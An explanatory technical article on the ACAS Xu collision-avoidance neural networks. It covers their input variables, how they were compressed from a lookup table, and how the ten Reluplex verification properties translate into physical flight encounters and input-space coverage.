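# ACAS Xu input boxes as physically meaningful domains for neural network verification

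## What is ACAS Xu, and what does it mean to verify it over a box of inputs?

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, part of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is introducing the family's system for crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, as the successor to TCAS, which today's large airliners use. ACAS Xu tracks nearby traffic and, once a second, either leaves its own aircraft's course alone or tells the aircraft to turn. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the one it must avoid is called the intruder.

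An early neural-network version of ACAS Xu became a standard test case in formal verification, the field that tries to prove what a program does on every permitted input rather than a sample. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used it in *Reluplex* to demonstrate a new solver, and wrote ten claims about how the networks should behave. Each claim covers a range of distances, angles and speeds, such as all encounters where the intruder is a few hundred metres ahead and closing. These ranges describe physical situations in flight, whereas comparable ranges are hard to write down for networks that take images or text as input.

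### An encounter in seven numbers

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes an encounter between two aircraft using seven state variables.

| Variable | Meaning | Unit | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | ft | 0 to 60,760 |
| θ | bearing: angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | rad | −π to π |
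| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | rad | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | ft/s | 100 to 1,200 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | ft/s | 0 to 1,200 |
| τ | time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation | s | nine values, 0 to 100 |
| a_prev | previous advisory | – | one of five |

The first five variables describe the encounter in the horizontal plane. The angle θ gives the direction from the ownship to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading, and ψ gives the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's. Both angles are measured counter-clockwise, so the intruder is on the ownship's left when θ is positive and straight ahead when θ is zero. The aircraft fly in the same direction when ψ = 0 and in opposite directions when ψ = π or −π, so a head-on encounter has θ near zero and ψ near π or −π. Only τ accounts for height. When τ is zero,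 the aircraft have already lost vertical separation, and only horizontal distance keeps them apart.

For the five continuous variables, the last column of the table gives the operating range, the full interval on which the designers trained the networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, take these intervals as the conditions under which the system should keep aircraft safe. The distance limit of 60,760 ft is ten nautical miles, beyond which the system issues no turns. The ownship's speed ranges from roughly 59 to 711 knots, while the intruder may also hover, as a helicopter can.

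The system has five outputs, called advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3 degrees per second, so even a strong turn takes a minute to reverse the aircraft's direction. ACAS Xu can also advise vertical manoeuvres, but the networks that researchers verified cover only turns.

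### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X computed the turning rules rather than writing them by hand. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action in a given state leads to various next states with known probabilities, and assigned penalties to outcomes such as a collision or a needless alert. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the outcomes to compute a score for each advisory in each state. The score measures how well the encounter is expected to go if the ownship follows that advisory now and the best available ones afterwards.

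The result is a lookup table with five scores at each of 120 million points on a grid over the seven variables. These 600 million numbers take up over 2 GB. According to Julian and colleagues, the computation first produces hundreds of gigabytes, which the designers reduced by a factor of 180 by dropping grid points where the scores vary smoothly. In flight, the measurements almost never fall exactly on a grid point, so the system uses the scores of the nearest one.

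The 2 GB table is too large for certified avionics hardware, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues put the acceptable size at under 120 MB. They first tried decision trees, but trees of up to 100 MB still picked a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of states. A single 2.4 MB neural network, trained to imitate the table's scores, picked a different advisory in about 2% of states.

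That network was small enough but took about fifty times as long as the table to produce an advisory, a serious problem on old processors that may have to handle 30 intruders within a second. The table already limits τ to nine values and the previous advisory to five, so the designers trained a separate, much smaller network for each of the 45 combinations. The system evaluates only the network that matches the current τ and previous advisory. The other five of the seven variables (ρ, θ, ψ and the two speeds) are the inputs to that network.

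Each of the 45 networks that Katz and colleagues verified has five inputs, five outputs (one score per advisory) and six hidden layers with 300 nodes in total. The nodes are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With 50 nodes per layer, each network has 13,305 adjustable numbers. The 45 networks together have about 600,000, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each, consistent with the "less than 3MB" that Katz and colleagues report.

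N(x,y) denotes the network for the x-th previous advisory and the y-th value of τ. The advisories, in order, are COC, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the values of τ are 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. N(1,1) is therefore the network for when the previous advisory was COC, which calls for no turn, and the two aircraft have already lost vertical separation. N(2,3) is for when the previous advisory was weak left and five seconds remain before vertical separation is lost. Bak and Tran list 50 instead of 40, but this doesn't change the numbering.

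In the verified networks, the advisory with the lowest score is the best one. A requirement that "the score for COC is not minimal" therefore means that the network must not declare the ownship clear of conflict (COC). The 2018 account by Julian and colleagues instead treats the highest score as best, and its small networks have 45 nodes per layer, compared with 50 in the verified networks. The two sets of networks are closely related, but a number measured on one may not hold for the other.

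### The prototype and the standardised system

Katz and colleagues call their 45 networks an "early prototype", and Bak and Tran use the same phrase in their title. This caution is justified because ACAS Xu itself has developed independently of the networks. It flew on NASA's Ikhana aircraft as early as 2014. In December 2020 RTCA, the American body that writes avionics standards, published the 1,935-page *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020). Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, announced a matching standard the same month, with a separate volume, *ED-275 Vol. II "Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu"* (2020), for the tracking and threat-resolution algorithms.

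Equipment still has to be certified after a standard is published. In September 2023 an FAA presentation, Maggard's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), still listed ACAS Xu among the variants "in different stages of development". A draft FAA order, *Air-to-Air Radar (ATAR) for Traffic Surveillance* (2025), defines two classes of radar with added features to support ACAS Xu. The final order took effect on 26 February 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's trade report *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*. In April 2026 the FAA was still finalising its certification standards for detect-and-avoid systems, the wider category that includes ACAS Xu, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026). A proof about the 45 networks, or a fault in them, is therefore a result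 about a research prototype and does not carry over to equipment built to the 2020 standard.

### What a solver proves over a box

Engineers usually test collision-avoidance logic by simulating many encounters and counting the near mid-air collisions (NMACs). Bak and Tran define an NMAC as a state in which the horizontal distance is under 500 ft and τ is zero. Julian and colleagues simulated ten million encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise. Their final set of small networks had an NMAC probability of 1.451 in 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table, but reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often (3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7%).

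Figures like these are good evidence of typical performance but give little evidence about the worst input. A lookup table has a finite number of entries, so a program could read them all given enough time. But a network accepts any real numbers in its operating range, so there are always infinitely many untested inputs between any two tested ones. Julian and colleagues concede that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour on all of them, and point to formal methods for that guarantee.

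A formal claim needs a precise set of inputs. For the ACAS Xu networks that set is usually an input box, which gives each input a lower bound l and an upper bound u of its own:

B = [l₁, u₁] × [l₂, u₂] × [l₃, u₃] × [l₄, u₄] × [l₅, u₅]

In geometry this is a hyperrectangle, a rectangle in five dimensions. A property then pairs the box with a condition P on the five scores, and it holds for a network N if

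for every x in B, N(x) satisfies P.

For example, φ3, the third of the ten original properties, requires that a network not report "clear of conflict" (COC) when a fast intruder is close ahead and flying towards the ownship. Its input box has ρ between 1,500 and 1,800 ft, θ between −0.06 and 0.06 rad, ψ at least 3.10 rad, the ownship's speed at least 980 ft/s and the intruder's at least 960 ft/s. The definition gives no upper bounds for ψ or the two speeds, so these come from the operating range, which limits ψ to π rad and both speeds to 1,200 ft/s. P is the condition that COC does not have the lowest score.

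The box does not include τ or the previous advisory, because these two values determine which network is used. A property must therefore also specify the networks it applies to. Katz and colleagues state φ3 for 42 of the 45 networks, so it needs a separate proof for each one and could fail for one while holding for the others.

To check such a claim, a solver takes the box B and the negation of P and searches for an input x in B whose output violates P. The search has three possible outcomes.

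- If the solver finds such an input, it answers SAT, for "satisfiable", and returns the input. This is a counterexample, and it shows that the property is false for that network.
- If the solver establishes that no such input exists, it answers UNSAT. The property then holds at every point of the box, including all those that no simulation has visited.
- If the solver reaches its time limit first, the result is a timeout. The property may be true or false, and the box may contain a counterexample or none.

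The labels refer to the search for a violation, not to the property itself, so "unsatisfiable" means that no input in the box violates the property.

Katz and colleagues prove that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their solver proved φ1, a property about distant and much slower intruders, for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took a total of about 110 hours, even though the networks are tiny by the standards of most machine learning.

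Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once on the input and comparing the scores. An UNSAT answer has no such simple check, so it is only as reliable as the solver. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and added safeguards against rounding errors, but they state that these safeguards increase confidence in the results without guaranteeing them. Their UNSAT results are therefore strong evidence, but fall slightly short of mathematical proof.

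### Three questions to ask of any box

A solver will accept any lower and upper bounds on the five ACAS Xu inputs, but whether its answer is useful to someone flying the aircraft depends on which encounters those bounds include.

The φ3 box is easy to describe in words, and a pilot could judge from the description whether the demand on the network is sensible. Turning a description into a box is harder. "On course to pass within 4,000 feet" is a natural description of an intruder, and Julian and colleagues give a formula for the predicted miss distance. But the formula uses all five inputs together, while a box bounds each input separately. Any box therefore either leaves out some encounters that fit the description or includes some that do not.

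Whether the states in the box could occur in real flight depends on the aircraft. An ownship speed of 1,200 ft/s is above the speed of sound at sea level, about 1,116 ft/s, while one of the two radar classes that the FAA draft ties to ACAS Xu is for ownships that fly at 40 to 200 knots, or roughly 68 to 338 ft/s. Such an aircraft cannot reach most of the prototype's speed range. A proof that includes impossible states still holds for the possible ones. But if the solver returns SAT, the counterexample may be a state that no aircraft can produce, in which case it shows a fault in the network but not a danger in the air.

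The last question is whether the states are reachable, meaning that they can arise in an encounter where the system has been giving the advisories all along. Many physically possible states may not be reachable. For example, two aircraft can be 300 ft apart at the same height, which is already an NMAC. But if the system has been tracking the intruder since it was ten nautical miles away, they can get there only if the earlier advisories failed to keep them apart. The previous advisory adds another restriction, because the system uses N(5,1) only if it advised a strong right turn one second before.

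The list of bounds and some knowledge of aircraft are enough to answer the first two questions. Reachability also depends on how both aircraft move and on what the networks advised in the preceding seconds. A property over a box is an open-loop claim about one evaluation of one network. Determining which states are reachable requires closed-loop analysis, which follows the networks and the aircraft together over time and takes much more computation.

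## What flight situations do the ten original boxes describe?

Katz and colleagues define the ten properties in an appendix to *Reluplex*. The table gives their bounds in the original units (feet, radians and feet per second). "Any" means the definition sets no bound, so the operating range applies. In N(x,y), x stands for the previous advisory and y for the value of τ.

| | Description | ρ | θ | ψ | v_own | v_int | Networks | Required output |
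|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | distant, much slower intruder | ≥ 55,947.691 | any | any | ≥ 1,145 | ≤ 60 | all 45 | COC score at most 1,500 |
| φ2 | as φ1 | ≥ 55,947.691 | any | any | ≥ 1,145 | ≤ 60 | the 36 with x ≥ 2 | COC score not the highest |
| φ3 | intruder directly ahead, flying towards the ownship | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | ≥ 3.10 | ≥ 980 | ≥ 960 | all but N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9) | COC score not the lowest |
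| φ4 | intruder directly ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0 | ≥ 1,000 | 700 to 800 | as φ3 | COC score not the lowest |
| φ5 | near intruder approaching from the left | 250 to 400 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −π to −π + 0.005 | 100 to 400 | 0 to 400 | N(1,1) | strong right lowest |
| φ6 | intruder sufficiently far away | 12,000 to 62,000 | 0.7 to π, or −π to −0.7 | −π to −π + 0.005 | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | N(1,1) | COC lowest |
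| φ7 | large vertical separation | 0 to 60,760 | −π to π | −π to π | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | N(1,9) | neither strong turn lowest |
| φ8 | large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | 0 to 60,760 | −π to −0.75π | −0.1 to 0.1 | 600 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 | N(2,9) | weak left or COC lowest |
| φ9 | nearby intruder, previous advisory weak right | 2,000 to 7,000 | −0.4 to −0.14 | −π to −π + 0.01 | 100 to 150 | 0 to 150 | N(3,3) | strong left lowest |
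| φ10 | far-away intruder | 36,000 to 60,760 | 0.7 to π | −π to −π + 0.01 | 900 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 | N(4,5) | COC lowest |

Strictly speaking, φ6 covers two boxes, one with the intruder on the left and one with it on the right.

The second table converts the same bounds into nautical miles, degrees and knots. Its figures, and all the closing speeds, turning distances and volume shares below, are calculated from the published bounds and not taken from *Reluplex*. The turning distances rest on two idealisations that Bak and Tran also use: the intruder flies straight, and the ownship follows its advisory exactly and at once.

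| | Distance | Where the intruder is | Intruder's course | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1, φ2 | 9.2 to 10 nmi | anywhere | any | 678 to 711 kn | 0 to 36 kn | all nine values |
| φ3 | 0.25 to 0.30 nmi | within 3.4° of the nose | opposite, within 2.4° | 581 to 711 kn | 569 to 711 kn | all nine values |
| φ4 | 0.25 to 0.30 nmi | within 3.4° of the nose | exactly the same | 592 to 711 kn | 415 to 474 kn | all nine values |
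| φ5 | 250 to 400 ft | 11° to 23° left of the nose | opposite, within 0.3° | 59 to 237 kn | 0 to 237 kn | 0 s |
| φ6 | 2.0 to 10.2 nmi | at least 40° off the nose | opposite, within 0.3° | 59 to 711 kn | 0 to 711 kn | 0 s |
| φ7 | 0 to 10 nmi | anywhere | any | 59 to 711 kn | 0 to 711 kn | 100 s |
| φ8 | 0 to 10 nmi | behind, on the right | the same, within 5.7° | 355 to 711 kn | 355 to 711 kn | 100 s |
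| φ9 | 0.33 to 1.15 nmi | 8° to 23° right of the nose | opposite, within 0.6° | 59 to 89 kn | 0 to 89 kn | 5 s |
| φ10 | 5.9 to 10 nmi | at least 40° off the nose, on the left | opposite, within 0.6° | 533 to 711 kn | 355 to 711 kn | 20 s |

### An intruder straight ahead: φ3 and φ4

In φ3, two fast aircraft fly almost directly at each other from about a quarter of a nautical mile. The closing speed is the sum of their speeds, so it lies between 980 + 960 = 1,940 ft/s and 1,200 + 1,200 = 2,400 ft/s. They therefore meet after

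1,500 / 2,400 ≈ 0.6 s at the earliest, and 1,800 / 1,940 ≈ 0.9 s at the latest.

The system issues one advisory a second, so the aircraft pass each other before the next one.

A turn moves the aircraft sideways very little in that time. An aircraft flying at speed v and turning at a rate ω moves sideways by about ½vωt² in a short time t. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second (0.052 rad/s) moves the ownship 22 ft sideways in 0.93 seconds at 980 ft/s, and 12 ft in 0.63 seconds at 1,200 ft/s. Holding that turn rate at 1,200 ft/s would require a bank of about 63 degrees.

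If neither aircraft turns, any two aircraft in the φ3 box pass within about 150 ft of each other. Another 22 ft still leaves them far short of the 500 ft needed to avoid an NMAC. When τ is zero, every state in the box therefore leads to an NMAC whichever advisory the network gives. A policy optimised in a similar way tends to advise "clear of conflict" (COC) once a collision is unavoidable, although it is still natural to expect the network not to do so.

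For most of the 42 networks, the aircraft are still at different heights. In 32 of them, τ is five seconds or more, and by the time the aircraft lose vertical separation, they have passed each other and are at least 7,900 ft apart. The predicted paths therefore do not lead to a collision, though a turn may still be sensible, since τ is only a forecast and either aircraft could change its rate of climb.

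φ3 excludes the three networks where the previous advisory was COC and at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation. VNN-COMP, a competition for verification tools, instead applies φ1 to φ4 to all 45 networks. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* follows the competition's rules, and in its tests φ3 fails for exactly the three excluded networks and holds for the other 42. It is doubtful that these failures are faults, because the aircraft still have at least a minute of vertical separation left.

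In φ4 the ownship catches up with a slower aircraft from behind. The closing speed is only 200 to 500 ft/s, which leaves between three and nine seconds, and a turn can make a difference. If the intruder is directly ahead, an immediate strong turn gives a miss distance of about 270 ft in the fastest overtaking case (1,200 against 700 ft/s, from 1,500 ft) and more than 1,000 ft in the slowest (1,000 against 800 ft/s, from 1,800 ft). The φ4 box therefore contains both encounters that a turn can resolve and encounters that it can't, and the same property applies to both.

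The bounds of φ4 also vary between sources. MathWorks gives an intruder speed of 0 to 400 ft/s, while Katz and colleagues give 700 to 800 ft/s. With the slower intruder, the ownship catches up in 1.25 to 3 seconds. Results for "φ4" are therefore directly comparable only if the solvers were given the same box.

### Slices of a head-on encounter: φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10

Each of these four properties requires a particular advisory from a particular network. In all four, the intruder's heading is within 0.3 or 0.6 degrees of directly opposite the ownship's, a restriction that the verbal descriptions omit.

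The omission changes the meaning for φ5. The intruder in the φ5 box is ahead and to the left, flying the other way, and would pass about 50 to 155 ft to the ownship's left. "Approaching from the left" suggests an aircraft crossing the ownship's path from left to right, which would have ψ near −π/2, a value outside the box.

The narrow range of ψ probably comes from the way Katz and colleagues introduce the properties. They show a map of a head-on encounter from above, with the ownship at a fixed position and each point coloured by the advisory the network would give if the intruder were there. They want to prove that the regions that appear as a single colour contain no other advisory. Their map is for a previous advisory of COC and τ = 0, which is N(1,1), the network of φ5 and φ6. The boxes look like regions taken from such maps and extended over a small range of ψ. This is an inference,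 but it would explain why four otherwise different situations share the same heading.

This range of ψ is narrow even compared with the spacing of a lookup table. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) describes an open-source table of the same family with 41 evenly spaced values of ψ, nine degrees apart. A half-degree range next to −π contains only one of them. If the original table had similar spacing, the proofs of these four properties cover only slightly more than a single heading in the training data.

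The φ5 box covers distances of 250 to 400 ft at τ = 0, so every state in it is already an NMAC, which ACAS Xu is meant to prevent. A strong right turn is still the sensible response because it takes the ownship away from an aircraft on its left, and an NMAC need not end in a collision.

φ6 describes the opposite case, where the intruder is no threat. The distance alone does not guarantee that. Two aircraft 12,000 ft apart and flying straight at each other at full speed would meet in five seconds. What makes COC safe is the bound on θ, which keeps the intruder at least 40 degrees off the nose. An oncoming aircraft at that bearing passes to one side, and no pair in the box comes closer than about 7,700 ft if both fly straight. MathWorks drops the angle when it summarises φ6 as requiring COC whenever the aircraft are more than 12,000 ft apart. As a rule for a collision-avoidance system, that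 summary would be dangerous.

The φ6 box also extends to 62,000 ft, 1,240 ft past the end of the operating range. This is harmless in flight because the system gives COC beyond 60,760 ft without using the network. However, the property covers inputs that the network was not trained on and that the system would never pass to it.

φ10 makes a similar demand of a different network, N(4,5), for which the previous advisory was strong left and 20 seconds remain before vertical separation is lost. Here the distance is at least 36,000 ft and the intruder is on the left. If both aircraft fly straight they never come within about 23,000 ft of each other, so the ownship can stop turning. Unlike φ6, the property has no counterpart for an intruder on the right.

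φ9 is the most ordinary encounter of the ten. Both aircraft fly at no more than 89 knots, typical of a light aircraft or a small drone, and the distance is between a third of a nautical mile and just over one. The intruder is ahead on the right and flying the other way, five seconds remain before vertical separation is lost, and the system has been advising a weak right turn, which takes the ownship towards the intruder's path. φ9 requires the network to reverse that and advise strong left.

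The closing speed is 100 to 300 ft/s, so the intruder takes 6 to 69 seconds to draw level. The aircraft lose vertical separation before they pass, so the intruder is a threat anywhere in the box where the sideways distance is small enough. The ownship also has time to turn away. At the tightest corner of the box, an immediate strong left turn increases the miss distance from about 280 to about 440 ft, which is still just inside the NMAC limit, but in most of the box the ownship has much more room. Jia and Rinard chose φ9 for their experiments because the other nine properties involve values outside the range of the open-source table, which covers speeds of 50 to 200 ft/s.

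### A long time until the heights meet: φ7 and φ8

φ7 and φ8 apply to N(1,9) and N(2,9), which are both networks for τ = 100 seconds, so the "large" vertical separation in their descriptions is a condition on time rather than height. The aircraft might be only moderately far apart in height and converging slowly.

φ7 then requires that N(1,9) never advise a strong turn, for any values of the five inputs in the operating range. It is the only one of the ten that covers a network's whole range, and it is easy to justify: with 100 seconds in hand, a weak turn or none should be enough. It is also very hard to prove. The solver of Katz and colleagues timed out on it, and Jia and Rinard report that a later one, which could handle each case of φ1 to φ4 within ten minutes, needed 1.7 hours for φ7.

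In φ8 the intruder is behind the ownship on the right and flying in nearly the same direction. The system has been advising a weak left turn, away from the intruder. The network may continue that turn or end it, but it may not strengthen it or advise a right turn. The property requires steady advice more than avoidance, and the network violates it for at least one input.

Both boxes include ρ = 0, where one aircraft is directly above the other. The bearing θ is undefined there, but the boxes still pair ρ = 0 with a range of bearings, and a solver has to check all of these inputs.

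### φ1 and the origin of 55,947.691 ft

φ1 and φ2 share a box with an ownship flying at 678 knots or more and an intruder flying at 36 knots or less, or hovering. The lowest ownship speed, 1,145 ft/s, is already above the speed of sound at sea level. The NASA Ikhana, which carried ACAS Xu in the 2014 flight test, is a propeller-driven aircraft of the Predator B type and cannot fly anywhere near that fast. No ordinary unmanned aircraft could be the ownship in these two properties.

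The box also restricts the distance to a ring 4,812 ft wide at the outer edge of the operating range. An ownship flying straight towards the intruder crosses this ring in about four seconds and is then still more than 40 seconds away from the intruder.

Neither φ1 nor φ2 requires COC, although one would expect that for such a distant aircraft. φ1 requires only that the score for COC be at most 1,500, and φ2 only that COC not be the worst of the five advisories, so a network could satisfy both and still advise a turn. Most of the networks violate even φ2, because they tend to repeat the previous advisory.

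The strange figure of 55,947.691 ft makes sense once the inputs are in the form that the network uses internally. Distances in the tens of thousands and angles of about one would enter the first layer on very different scales, which makes training harder. Designers therefore usually normalise each input, by subtracting a typical value and dividing by a measure of its spread:

normalised value = (value − mean) / scale.

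MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists the constants, and the headers of the published network files contain the same ones.

| Input | Mean | Scale | Range after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | −0.3284 to 0.6799 |
| θ | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| ψ | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| v_own | 650 | 1,100 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| v_int | 600 | 1,200 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

With these constants, all three bounds of φ1 become round numbers:

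- distance: (55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 0.6
- ownship speed: (1,145 − 650) / 1,100 = 0.45
- intruder speed: (60 − 600) / 1,200 = −0.45

*Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the verification platform CAISAR, has the same three values in its machine-readable version of φ1, apart from rounding in the last digits.

Someone probably defined this box in the network's normalised coordinates and then converted it to feet. The distance bound almost certainly arose this way, since nobody would choose to specify a limit of nine nautical miles to a thousandth of a foot. This would also explain the odd pairing of a supersonic ownship with a nearly stationary intruder, because in normalised coordinates the box is a corner of the range, with one speed close to its maximum and the other close to its minimum.

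φ3 seems to have a mixed origin. Its speed bounds of 980 and 960 ft/s look arbitrary as a pair, but both are exactly 0.3 after normalisation. Its distances and angles are round only in feet and radians: 1,500 ft, for example, becomes −0.3035. The bounds of φ4, φ5, φ9 and φ10 are likewise round in flight units and mostly not in the network's. So the inference applies to φ1 and φ2, and perhaps to the two speeds in φ3, but not to the whole set.

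The constants also suggest that the training data may not have included the shortest distances. For the angles and speeds, the scale is the full width of the operating range, such as 1,200 − 100 = 1,100 for the ownship's speed. For distance, the width is 60,760 ft but the scale is 60,261, which is 499 less. The same rule would give this number if the smallest distance in the training data was 499 ft rather than zero. The whole φ5 box, at 250 to 400 ft, would then lie below the shortest training distance, and the proof of φ5 would cover only the network's extrapolation. However, the published ranges start at zero. The original data could settle the question, but Jia and Rinard report that the developers could not share it for regulatory reasons.

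Normalisation can also cause mistakes because, according to MathWorks, the networks exist in two versions. One accepts feet, radians and feet per second directly, while the version in the VNN-COMP collection needs normalised inputs. A solver given a box in the wrong units would report no error and return an answer about a different set of encounters.

### How much of the operating range the boxes cover

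To find what share of the five-dimensional operating range a box covers, divide the width of the box by the width of the range for each input and multiply the five results. For φ1 the two angles are unrestricted and contribute a factor of 1 each:

(4,812 / 60,760) × 1 × 1 × (55 / 1,100) × (60 / 1,200) ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%.

All five inputs are restricted in φ3:

(300 / 60,760) × (0.12 / 2π) × (0.0416 / 2π) × (220 / 1,100) × (240 / 1,200) ≈ 0.000000025,

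which is 2.5 parts in 100 million. The same calculation for the others gives the following shares, with φ6 cut off at the end of the operating range.

| Property | Share of the operating range |
|---|---|
| φ1, φ2 | 0.02% |
| φ3 | 2.5 in 100 million |
| φ4 | zero |
| φ5 | 0.6 in 100 million |
| φ6 | 0.05% |
| φ7 | 100% |
| φ8 | 0.11% |
| φ9 | 3.1 in 100 million |
| φ10 | 0.003% |

The share for φ4 is zero because φ4 fixes ψ at exactly 0, which gives its box no thickness in that dimension and therefore no volume. The property does not apply if the intruder's heading differs from the ownship's by even a thousandth of a degree.

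Forty of the 45 networks have no property of their own, so only φ1 to φ4 can apply to them. These four together cover about 0.02% of the input range. Coverage is about 0.07% for N(1,1), the subject of both φ5 and φ6. Only N(1,9) has a property that covers the whole range, and it rules out only strong turns.

These shares are not probabilities, because real encounters do not spread evenly over the operating range. A box that covers three parts in 100 million may matter more to a light aircraft than one that covers 0.02% at supersonic speed. The shares also depend on how distance is weighted. The calculation above weights every foot equally, but the area around the ownship grows with the square of the distance. Measured by area, φ1's ring makes up 15% of the circle around the ownship instead of 8% of the distance, and φ3's share falls to about 1.4 in a billion.

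A small box can still be hard to verify. φ3 and φ9 cover almost the same share of the input space, but in the experiments of Katz and colleagues φ3 took an average of 11 minutes per network and φ9 took almost 28 hours. Their solver splits a problem into cases according to whether a given node outputs zero or a positive value, and it needed an average of 1,240 splits per network for φ3 and 227,002 for φ9. Jia and Rinard note that φ9 is usually the slowest of the ten for many other solvers too.

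### What the properties were for

Katz and colleagues list three aims for the ten properties: to show that the networks give no unnecessary turns, that regions of the same advisory contain no inconsistent ones, and that strong turns do not appear when τ is high. They describe φ5 to φ10 as checks for "consistent behavior" in a specific region. These aims are narrower than those of a safety case for a collision-avoidance system, for which the ten would be a strange selection. One is about aircraft already in an NMAC, another forbids COC when no advisory can help, and two require an ownship that flies faster than sound. Jia and Rinard call the whole set a "sanity check" on the trained networks, although they also refer to the ten as safety properties.

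This is a good defence of the boxes. A check of this kind needs a situation where the right answer is obvious, and it doesn't matter much whether the situation is common or whether the aircraft can still escape. φ5 is useful because a network that turned left towards an aircraft 300 ft away on the left would be faulty, however the two aircraft had got there. Extreme input values are also a reasonable place to look for faults in a trained network, so even the supersonic corner in φ1 has some purpose.

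The defence does not extend to Katz and colleagues' claim, in their introduction, to have proved that COC will always be issued if the intruder is sufficiently far away. That claim rests on φ6 and φ10, which cover only two of the 45 networks and only intruders flying within about half a degree of the opposite direction. For a distant intruder on any other course, none of the ten properties requires COC. φ1 and φ2 only restrict COC's score, φ7 only rules out strong turns, and φ8 allows either COC or a weak left turn.

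CAISAR gives three examples of what one might want to verify about ACAS Xu: that it never advises COC when an intruder is nearby, never gives an advisory that may result in a collision, and never advises a strong turn where a weak one would do. φ3 and φ4 cover a small part of the first, and φ7 is related to the third. None of the ten properties expresses the second, and no choice of bounds would fill that gap.

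## Why can a box over five sensor inputs carry a meaning?

A reader can translate each of the ten boxes, including the narrow and oddly placed ones, into an encounter between two aircraft. Four features of ACAS Xu make this possible: the inputs are physical quantities with units, each input has a limited range, the lookup table has scores for every part of that range, and an expert can often judge a whole region at once. Each of these is true only to a degree.

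### Quantities with units

Every value between 1,500 and 1,800 ft is a possible distance to an intruder, and an intruder at 1,650 ft is in a situation between those at the two ends. A phrase such as "about a quarter of a nautical mile away" can therefore describe an interval on one input. A box restricts each input separately, so five such phrases joined by "and" describe it completely. No such phrase would describe a bound on a combination of inputs, such as twice the distance plus the heading.

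However, the inputs are estimates rather than direct readings. Sensors are noisy, so ACAS Xu does not rely on a single state. As Julian and colleagues describe it, a filter produces several possible states, each with a weight, and the system picks the advisory with the best weighted sum of scores. In the verified networks, where low scores are good, that is the advisory *a* with the lowest value of

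b₁N_a(s₁) + b₂N_a(s₂) + …

Here s₁, s₂, … are the possible states, b₁, b₂, … are their weights, and N_a(s) is the network's score for *a* in state s.

If all these states lie in a verified box and all weights are positive, φ5 carries over to the sum, but φ3 may not. φ5 requires strong right to have the lowest score, and if it does in every state, it also has the lowest sum. φ3 only requires that COC not have the lowest score. Suppose one state places an oncoming intruder slightly to the left and another, with equal weight, slightly to the right. As an invented example, let the scores for COC, strong left and strong right be 2, 9 and 1 in the first state, and 2, 1 and 9 in the second. COC is not the lowest in either state, but it averages 2 and each strong turn averages 5, so the system would advise COC unless a weak turn scored lower. A proof of φ3 therefore applies to single states, while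 the advisory in flight can depend on several.

### Limits on every input

Geometry limits the two angles to a full circle. The limits on distance and speed are design decisions. The system issues no turns beyond 60,760 ft, and its designers chose which speeds it should handle. In a presentation on certifying neural networks, Pagetti (2023) gives predefined input ranges as the operational design domain of ACAS Xu (the conditions under which the system has to work).

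*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, by Wang, Pei and colleagues, presents a solver called ReluVal and gives the ranges a different role. It treats the intruder as an attacker who can choose any values within the aircraft's limits, such as a speed between 0 and 500 mph. A box then contains every choice the attacker can make, and a proof over the box covers them all.

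The limits help only if the person who writes the box keeps it within them. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues set both speeds to 10. If the unit is feet per second, as in the ten original properties, that is about 6 knots, a tenth of the lowest ownship speed in the operating range. ReluVal still returned a result. Inputs outside aviation have limits too, such as a pixel's smallest and largest values.

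### A reference for the whole range

For most trained networks, the correct answer is known only for a sample of inputs. The ACAS Xu networks have a reference for their whole operating range because they imitate a lookup table that covers it. The table has 120 million points, or about 2.67 million for each of the 45 networks. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) reports 2,662,704 inputs with known advisories for the network it studied, which fits this estimate.

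That exact figure is also a clue to the spacing of the unpublished table, because it equals 41 × 41 × 1,584. The open-source table that Jia and Rinard used has 41 values for each angle, and the original probably does too. The 1,584 would then be the number of combinations of distance and the two speeds, or about 12 values for each of the three on average. Only one number in 1,681 is divisible by 41 × 41, so a coincidence is unlikely.

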